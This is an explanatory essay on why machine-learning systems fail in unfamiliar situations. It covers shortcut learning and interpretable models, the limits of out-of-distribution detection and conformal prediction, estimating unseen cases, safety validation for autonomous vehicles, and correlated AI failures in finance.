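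In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard set-up, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to the loss of its reasoning after every action. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in the adapted set-up, which suggests that it could work out the rules of the games but often lost track of what it had learned in the standard one. Better memory alone also made a large difference in ACED.

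GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. On 96% of levels, with the adapted set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median among people who finished the level, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. Its notes recorded the objects in each game and the rules for how they moved. These rules gave the result of each possible action, so they were a causal model of the game. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs to model the guards' patrols in a maze game, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

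These results count against the claim that AI models can handle only situations close to their training examples. ARC Prize scored the models on games it had not made public, and the models worked out the rules by acting. However, the format had been public since March, so developers could have trained on games of the same kind. The games are also deterministic, so one try can be enough to learn what an action does in a given state, and they show when a level is complete. In ACED, an agent has to compare noisy batches of 400 units and is not told whether the repair is finished. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra had almost perfect scores on the games, but it reached only 56% on ACED even with its full history.

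Marcus had long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed and called the use of symbolic world models vindicating, but wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected the best performance where people can verify the answers, and "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### Proofs and the value of a checker

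Mathematics is the clearest example of an area where people can check the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits the model of that name with helping to solve long-standing open problems.

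No training text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, so a system that learned from past data can produce something well beyond those data. This contradicts the view that AI is necessarily backward-looking. The proof is weaker evidence that AI can reason about causes, because the definitions in a mathematical problem don't change while someone works on it, no hidden variable can affect the answer, and a failed attempt harms nobody.

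A mathematician can also check every attempt. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that verifies each step. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof in each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, and the checker identifies the correct proof. Without a checker, the system would typically produce about five correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, with no indication of which were correct.

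CausalDS found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, correctly answered 82% of yes-or-no causal tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 65% in all three. Only users who could recognise the right answer would benefit from the higher figure, and others would sometimes act on a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent, scoring 100% and 94% on the same two measures.

In an open-ended situation, nobody may be able to recognise the right answer in time. A hospital that changes its treatment policy on an agent's advice may wait months for the results, and it can't try 500 policies on its patients. If the winter is mild, deaths may fall even though the advice was bad.

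## Whether the failure can be seen before it happens

When nobody can recognise a wrong answer in time, people have to find the fault before they rely on the model, or have the system flag cases it can't handle. Premise 4 holds that opacity makes this harder. The best-known evidence comes from a medical project where researchers found a dangerous rule because one of their models was easy to read.

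### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors.

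*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. Another model in the project, made of readable rules, had a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

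The rule's forecast is correct, but using it to decide whom to send home would lead to deaths. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Those with asthma go to intensive care, where 6% die, but 25% would die if they were sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records estimates $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$, which is 6%, but the hospital needs $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{home}))$, which is 25%. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send home the patients with asthma and raise their risk of death from 6% to 25%.

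A held-out test can't reveal this failure, because the patients in the test also had intensive care. Caruana (2022) points out that a model scores better on the test if it learns the pattern. The same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but it would need to be repaired before doctors used it to choose treatments.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without those patients, but worried about similar rules that they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

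Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient dies, and $g$ converts the probability of death into log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, changes the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features, and the model uses only ten pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so in this case the readable model was no less accurate.

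The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had noticed neither pattern, although it had readable models. The heart rate curve also revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

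Finding a bad rule is easier than replacing it. Setting the asthma term to zero would give these patients roughly the average risk, 11% in the example above, which is less than half the true figure. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not work either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, another of its 46 features. If hospitals almost never sent such patients home, the records won't contain the right number, and somebody has to estimate it from medical knowledge.

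### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model does as well. She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income.

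Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that are about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

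Rudin also objects to the usual alternative of keeping the black box and building a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches only 90% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations to believe. It can also match the black box's outputs well without showing how the black box produces them. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

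Readable models are less accurate on some tasks. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make parts of such systems readable without losing those gains. Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Rudin also acknowledges that readable models can take a lot of expert time and computation to build, which she considers worthwhile when a mistake could ruin someone's life.

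A readable model can also be wrong about causes, as the asthma rule was. Caruana and colleagues warn against treating their curves as causal, because adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves for the other features. Their curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, but the model can't show whether it does.

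People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see its formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. The model's prices were much too high for a few odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note to tell people that the apartments were unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them.

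This result is stronger evidence against showing the formula to everyone who uses a model than against Rudin's proposal. The participants were members of the public pricing one apartment at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers were looking for faults in a whole model before anyone used it. An expert with time to check the whole model has a better chance of finding its faults, but the overlooked chest-pain rule suggests that experts miss some too.

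### What explanations reveal about shortcuts

Since many systems will remain black boxes, it matters whether explanation methods can detect a shortcut. Most methods for images are attribution methods, which produce saliency maps like those in the chest X-ray study. In a famous example, saliency maps highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and people took this as proof that the model relied on the watermark.

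Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that inference with photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. A third had no watermarks. The models trained on the first set relied on the watermark, with an AUC of 0.92 on similar photographs and 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative.

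Five popular attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of which set the model had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods gave the area the most importance for models trained without any watermarks. Their importance maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter that does not use the model.

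So a bright patch on such a map is a reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence that the model relies on that part of the image. The X-ray researchers addressed this by also editing the images.

These maps also miss shortcuts that depend on something being absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added an artificial patch to some training images. The model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A map of a misclassified sheep can't highlight a patch that isn't in the picture. The paper's own method, which traces the mistake back to the training images, did find the patch there.

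Some newer methods do better when researchers plant a shortcut and vary its strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores recognisable concepts instead of pixels. Its scores tracked the models' growing reliance on the shortcut over 11 levels of strength, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image data sets. None of three versions of a rival method tracked that reliance reliably on both data sets. The researchers knew what they had planted, but a developer usually has to find out what to look for.

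That search is still difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image models when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. Methods based on explanations generally worked better than others. The most consistent one makes small changes to images until the model's answer flips, then trains the model further on those images. But most methods need labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature. A program that groups the images automatically, by clustering attribution maps, had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Small groups also make it hard to check a correction. If only 1% of 200 validation images lack the shortcut, the developer has two images to test the correction on.

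For text, *UNMASK* (2026) proposes a more direct search. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels, suggests superficial patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, and writes each one as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. Another language model then edits texts to check whether each pattern affects the classifier's answers.

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into features that people can often name. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents software that shows how these features relate to a classifier's predictions and errors. In a model that sorts news articles, for example, one feature responds to sports statistics. If a feature responded to the name of a news agency, a developer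 might suspect a shortcut. To confirm it, they would have to change the feature and see whether the prediction changed, as the Othello researchers did with their network's internal representation of the board.

Explanations can also be too vague to check. In *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) interviewed 22 finance professionals, several of whom said that explanation tools had solved the problem of opacity. Another described credit models that explained a refusal as "length of employment", without indicating whether the applicant had been in the job too long or not long enough. Even a complete explanation of the pneumonia researchers' neural network would have left their question open, because it would have shown only that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor would still have had to know about intensive care to interpret that.

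### Scores that should signal a novel case

A system could also watch for unfamiliar inputs while it is in use. This is out-of-distribution detection. The detector gives each input a score for how familiar it looks, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. If $f_k(x)$ is the network's output for class $k$, the confidence is

$$\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

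Other detectors measure the distance from the input to the training examples, usually in the network's internal features.

Confidence can be a bad guide far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a very common kind of network, which divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each one. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region that has no end. From there on, the outputs and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the distance.

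Suppose that, at distance $d$, the outputs are $0.3d$ for "cat" and $0.1d$ for "dog". The confidence in "cat" is then $1/(1 + e^{-0.2d})$, which is 73% at a distance of 5, 98% at 20 and 99.995% at 50. It approaches 100% even though the network had no training data that far out. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a very mild condition, so no confidence threshold can flag these inputs.

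The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Nor does it contradict the finding that networks often drift towards a cautious, constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, because those experiments moved inputs only a limited distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different kind of network, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, has low confidence far from them. For ordinary networks, they added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on these images and slightly altered versions of them. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with little effect on accuracy.

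Some systems refuse to answer when an input is close to the boundary between two classes. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that this makes sense where there are many training examples, because the boundary runs where the classes overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends on the model's design, so an input's distance from it is a poor measure of whether the answer is reliable. They recommend sending every input with a rare combination of features to a person.

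A score based only on inputs can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as the child playing with the barometer. Similarly, the asthma patients whom a hospital wrongly sends home look just like those in the records.

### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Even when novel cases do look different, a detector can learn only so much from familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a theorem they first published in 2022. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar cases, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the familiar and novel cases are. They proved that no algorithm can do this, except in trivial settings.

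Suppose, for example, that familiar patients have temperatures spread evenly between 36°C and 40°C, and that a new disease will account for half of all future patients. In one future, the new patients all have temperatures between 38°C and 40°C. The best detector for the new disease flags everyone in that range and is wrong about 25% of patients, all of them familiar patients with temperatures in that range. In the other future, the new patients are all between 36°C and 38°C, and the best detector flags that range instead. The training data are identical in both futures. A detector that flags the upper range is wrong about 75% of patients in the second future. No detector can be wrong about fewer than 50% of patients in both futures.

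Detection is difficult here because familiar and novel patients overlap, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that it remains impossible in general even when no case could be both familiar and novel. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the detector can't determine whether more data would fill a gap with familiar cases.

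Detection is possible under certain conditions. One is that novel cases always lie at least some known distance from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example, and with enough examples it will make few mistakes. Another is that familiar and novel cases don't overlap and the probabilities of one or the other vary smoothly. These assumptions are plausible for telling X-rays from holiday photographs, but less so for telling a common disease from a new one with similar symptoms.

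This helps explain why detectors do reasonably well on standard benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the familiar and novel images in many popular benchmarks are well separated, which is what distance-based detectors need. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a realistic shift, such as a hospital's new scanner or a gradual change in how people use credit. Some of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees monitor their models continuously with statistical tests for drift. One said drift is sometimes obvious but can happen very fast, and that stepping in early enough is often hard.

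### A guarantee that depends on familiar conditions

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The engineer sets aside $n$ labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on and calculates a score $s(x, y)$ for each, which is high when the model fits the true answer badly. For a guarantee of $1 - \alpha$, they take the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. Call this score $q$. The set for a new input is then

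$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le q \,\}.$$

With 99 cases and a 90% guarantee, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at most $q$. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the method works for black boxes.

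Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, but it fails in the same situations. The barometer forecaster gives a 90% chance to whatever the needle suggests. If the score is 1 minus the probability given to the actual weather, it is 0.1 on about 89 of 99 past days and 0.9 on the rest. For a guarantee of 80%, $q$ is the 80th smallest score, which is almost always 0.1. Each set therefore contains only the forecast and is right on 90% of days, above the guarantee. Once the child starts moving the needle, the sets are right on 50% of days, but they are no larger than before, so the forecaster gets no warning.

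If only the input frequencies have changed, and the engineer knows how, weighting the old cases can restore the guarantee. If the mechanism has changed, the engineer needs labelled cases from the new conditions. Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If one patient in 20 has a rare disease, a 90% guarantee can hold while the sets are wrong for all of those patients.

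### Choosing when to hand over

A system that detects a doubtful case can abstain and pass it to a person. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans a month, and 100 of them show something its training didn't cover. A detector gives each scan a novelty score, normally distributed around 0 for familiar scans and around 2 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. This is a good detector, with an AUC of 0.92. The last two columns give the total harm, measured in handovers, excluding novel scans that the hospital correctly hands over.

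| Hand over scans that score above | Needless handovers | Novel scans missed | Cost if a miss is as bad as 20 needless handovers | Cost if it is as bad as 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 2 | 4,990 | 5,350 |
| 1 | 1,571 | 16 | 1,891 | 4,771 |
| 2 | 225 | 50 | 1,225 | 10,225 |
| 3 | 13 | 84 | 1,693 | 16,813 |

If missing a novel scan is as bad as 20 needless handovers, 2 is the best of the four thresholds, even though the model then reads half the novel scans without any warning. If a miss is as bad as 200 needless handovers, the threshold should be 1, and doctors have to check nearly 1,600 ordinary scans a month. The trade-off gets worse when novel scans are rarer. With one novel scan a month instead of 100, a threshold of 1 would still produce nearly 1,600 needless handovers, for an 84% chance of catching that one scan.

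The hospital can measure needless handovers in advance by running the detector on ordinary scans. It can't measure the misses without examples of the novel scans, and if it had those, it could have trained on them. If the novel scans' scores centre on 1 instead of 2, a threshold of 1 misses 50 of them instead of 16, and no test on ordinary scans would have shown the difference.

Abstaining also takes time when a person has to decide instead. A radiologist can look at a scan the next morning, but Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a system working in milliseconds can't wait for a person. It needs a safe way to stop, like the switch that halts a train when the driver lets go.

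Language models can abstain by answering that the data don't settle a question, and in CausalDS, GPT-6 Astra was usually right about when to abstain. But the questions in that test came with a written description of the situation that named the unrecorded causes. The pneumonia records, by contrast, contained no note that patients with asthma had gone to intensive care.

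## How unfamiliar situations change the probability of harm

A fault that nobody finds in advance does no harm until the system meets a situation that exposes it. The system must then make an error, and the error must hurt somebody. Adding these up over every situation $s$ that the system might meet gives the probability of harm from its errors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_s P(s) \, P(\text{error} \mid s) \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{error}, s)$$

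Suppose a delivery robot travels along pavements and predicts how the people, dogs and bicycles around it will move. $P(s)$ is the share of its encounters of kind $s$, such as a child on a scooter. $P(\text{error} \mid s)$ is the chance that it mispredicts such an encounter, and $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{error}, s)$ is the chance that the wrong prediction injures someone.

| Factor | How the premises affect it |
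|---|---|
| $P(s)$ | Premise 4 holds that systems in use meet changed situations, so unfamiliar ones have a larger share than in training |
| $P(\text{error} \mid s)$ | Premise 1 implies that it is low for common situations, which dominate the average error. Premises 2 and 3 imply that it can be high where causes or circumstances have changed |
| $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{error}, s)$ | Premise 4 also holds that models are opaque, so users are less likely to notice an error in time |

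Premise 2 doesn't raise any of these factors by itself, since a robot that relies on associations makes no extra errors while those associations hold. The factors multiply, so a high value of one may not matter if another is close to zero. For example, a light robot that moves at walking pace can misjudge many dogs without injuring anyone.

Average error can be a poor guide to risk. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models with noisy sensors, points out that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in a car's planned path but carry different risks if one concentrates its failures in the severe cases.

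Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the failure rate of a driving system as a similar sum and notes that nobody can fully know how often each input will occur. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation. But a log of past encounters can be used to estimate how often the system will encounter something that isn't in the log.

### How often something new turns up

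The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. Their estimate of the probability that the next item will be of an unseen kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of items seen so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If the robot's log has 10,000 encounters, and 120 of them were of a kind that appears only once, about 1.2% of future encounters will be of a kind not in the log.

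This works because 120 of the 10,000 encounters in the log, the ones whose kind appears only once, would each have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999. The next encounter is in much the same position as any of those 10,000, so the chance that it will be new is about 120 in 10,000.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of this estimate is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points, and usually much less.

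Now suppose the robot misjudges 0.1% of encounters of familiar kinds and 20% of those of unseen kinds.

| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Error rate | Errors per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98.8% | 0.1% | 988 |
| Unseen | 1.2% | 20% | 2,400 |
| All | 100% | 0.34% | 3,388 |

About 71% of the errors come from the 1.2% of encounters that involve unseen kinds. Halving the error rate on familiar kinds would remove only 15% of all errors, while halving it on unseen kinds would remove 35%. If a model that had learned how people and animals move could cut the error rate on unseen kinds from 20% to 2%, total errors would fall by nearly two-thirds.

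The developers can estimate the 20% by leaving out one of the 120 one-off encounters, retraining the robot on the rest of the data, testing it on the encounter they left out, and repeating this for each encounter. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell 20% from 2%.

A model may need several examples of a kind of case before it handles that kind well. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore estimate the share of future cases that belong to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a threshold of five, they got about 95% both for recordings from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence that the problem is general, but this evidence is weak because 275 admissions spread over a long list of codes will leave most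 codes with fewer than five patients in any hospital. A model may also do well on a kind with few examples if it has learned from similar kinds.

The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the cases. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 motion recordings into 14 kinds by activity, and into 78 when they also used the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. If the robot's developers counted every coat colour as a separate kind of pedestrian, nearly every encounter would be new. They need to separate the cases that call for different predictions, and deciding which cases those are takes some knowledge of what makes pedestrians move.

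Good and Turing's method also assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as the log. It covers things that were always possible but rare, such as a man carrying a ladder. If a city legalises electric scooters next year, the share of unseen kinds could be far above 1.2%, and no one could tell this from the log.

### Why testing cannot easily settle the matter

One could try to avoid these estimates by running the system and counting injuries. Suppose the true probability of an injury is $p$ per encounter. The chance of seeing no injuries in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

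$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$ (the "rule of three" in statistics). So a robot that gets through 10,000 encounters without injuring anyone might still injure up to 300 people in a million encounters.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

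The required distances are much shorter for more common events. At a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives about 4 million miles without a reported injury. A large commercial fleet also covers distance far faster than 100 test cars. Crash statistics can therefore eventually show how safe the cars are, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

These calculations treat all miles as alike. A fleet that has driven only in dry weather provides little evidence about how it will drive in snow, however many miles it has covered. If the developer changes the software, the earlier miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the change did not affect how the vehicles drive.

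Developers can get around part of the problem by staging rare situations. If they send child-sized dummies in front of the robot 1,000 times and it misjudges 50 of them, they have measured $P(\text{error} \mid s)$ as 5% for that situation without waiting years for it to occur. But they can't stage a situation they haven't thought of, and staging doesn't measure $P(s)$, which they need to work out how much the situation adds to the overall risk.

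Developers who test a model on data like its training data should expect it to perform worse in the field than in tests. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, go further and argue that performance in the field is necessarily lower, because a finite data set can't cover an unbounded set of events. That claim is too strong, since a robot tested mostly on hard cases may do better on ordinary streets.

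### Engineering for hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when an emergency brake works as designed but mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Burton uses the standard to trace how such a failure happens. Something in the input (a "triggering condition" in the standard) exposes a weakness in the model. The model gives a wrong output, and the later checks don't catch it before the car acts.

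Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain what the standard requires. Engineers identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they will tolerate. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and change the design or restrict the car's use if these are serious enough. They test the known hazardous scenarios and must show that the remaining risk from unknown ones also meets the criterion, usually through exploratory driving and long fleet tests. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars and checking whether its risk estimate was right.

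The standard's example is automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, so the criterion is that unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Suppose a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, or one every 2 million kilometres. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 6 million kilometres of driving without an unintended stop. The criterion is strict in that most unintended stops don't cause a collision, but it is also lenient because the brake won't prevent every collision it is meant to prevent.

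Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing test driving and found that all had gaps and none could fully replace road tests. Some research tries to turn unknown hazards into known ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes using genetic algorithms to uncover rare events by repeatedly varying simulated scenarios and keeping the most dangerous. Such a search can find a bad combination of speed, rain and glare that no engineer had considered, but not a hazard that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

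Varshney and Alemzadeh include this gap in knowledge in their definition of safety, which is minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. An outcome is a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a bad film recommendation doesn't count. Risk is the expected severity, which can be calculated when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities. Suppose engineers expect each of two robots to injure three people per million encounters, but the estimate for the first is based on 100 million encounters and the estimate for the second on 10,000 encounters and some assumptions. The robots have the same estimated risk, but the second is less safe by this definition.

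Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest, among other remedies, a safety reserve, like the extra strength engineers build into a bridge. The developer compares each model with the best one for each of a range of possible conditions, and picks the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the earlier example of cows and camels, following the background is the best rule on the original farms, but in the new region its error rate is 80 percentage points higher than the best rule's. Following the animal's shape has an error rate 5 points above the best rule's on the original farms and is the best rule in the new region, so the developer would choose shape. This works only if the developer includes the new region among the possible conditions.

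### When errors coincide

The formula for harm covers one encounter at a time, but the harm an error does can depend on what else is going wrong. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, one hospital fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in a million. If all 100 run the same model with the same weakness, they may have no failures on 99 days and 100 failures on the next. The average is the same in both cases, but an ambulance can't divert to the next hospital when all of them have failed.

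Ordinary software already fails in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, and people had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

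### Financial crises

Economists have worked out these problems in most detail for finance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, think AI suits the everyday supervision of banks, where data are plentiful, rules are stable and mistakes do little damage. AI is less suited to preventing financial crises, because it has few examples to learn from. A typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis one year in 43. A model trained on 40 years of one country's market data would have about 10,000 trading days to learn from, but perhaps only one crisis.

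Data from other countries are of limited help because crises differ in their details. Weaknesses such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets under stress recur, but supervisors close off the routes by which the last crisis spread, so the next one tends to start somewhere they aren't monitoring. Before 2008, nobody had a full view of the market for products built from risky mortgages, and the authorities learned only afterwards which data they had needed. Past data also don't show how today's bankers and officials would react to severe stress, and, as Lucas argued, those reactions change with the rules.

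Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that reliability is lowest when the stakes are highest, which he calls wrong-way risk. In the formula, $P(\text{error} \mid s)$ and the cost of an error are high in the same situations. Suppose a bank's model has a 1% chance of making an error on each of 999 calm days, when an error costs 1 unit, and a 50% chance on a single crisis day, when an error costs 10,000. The expected cost over the 1,000 days is about 5,010 units, nearly all from the crisis. Multiplying the average error rate (1.05%) by the average cost of an error across all days (11 units) and by 1,000 days gives about 115 units, more than 40 times too low.

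The 999 calm days also affect how people use the model. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes an AI version of the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. People come to trust a model that does well on simple, repetitive tasks, and competition pushes firms to give it harder ones. Its success on the simple tasks is evidence only about those tasks.

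People don't always correct for a model's unreliability in unfamiliar situations. Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. Human supervision may not help much either. Kroll and Berzins note that supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they tire of watching, misread what the system is doing or lose their skills through lack of practice. People also abandon an algorithm faster than a human adviser after seeing it make a mistake, so a visible failure could lead many firms to drop the same model, and the positions it recommended, at once.

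Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which is too fast for a central bank's committee to meet. When a shock arrives, a bank can stay, by holding or buying assets, or run, by selling and withdrawing its money. Suppose running costs 1 unit if no crisis follows, and staying costs 100 units if one does. The bank should then run if it puts the probability of a crisis above about 1%. If 50 banks make different estimates, some will run while others buy what they sell. If all 50 use the same model, their estimates pass 1% at the same moment, so they all sell and none is left to buy. Banks also have a reason to run first, because selling early limits their losses. When the investment firm Archegos failed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

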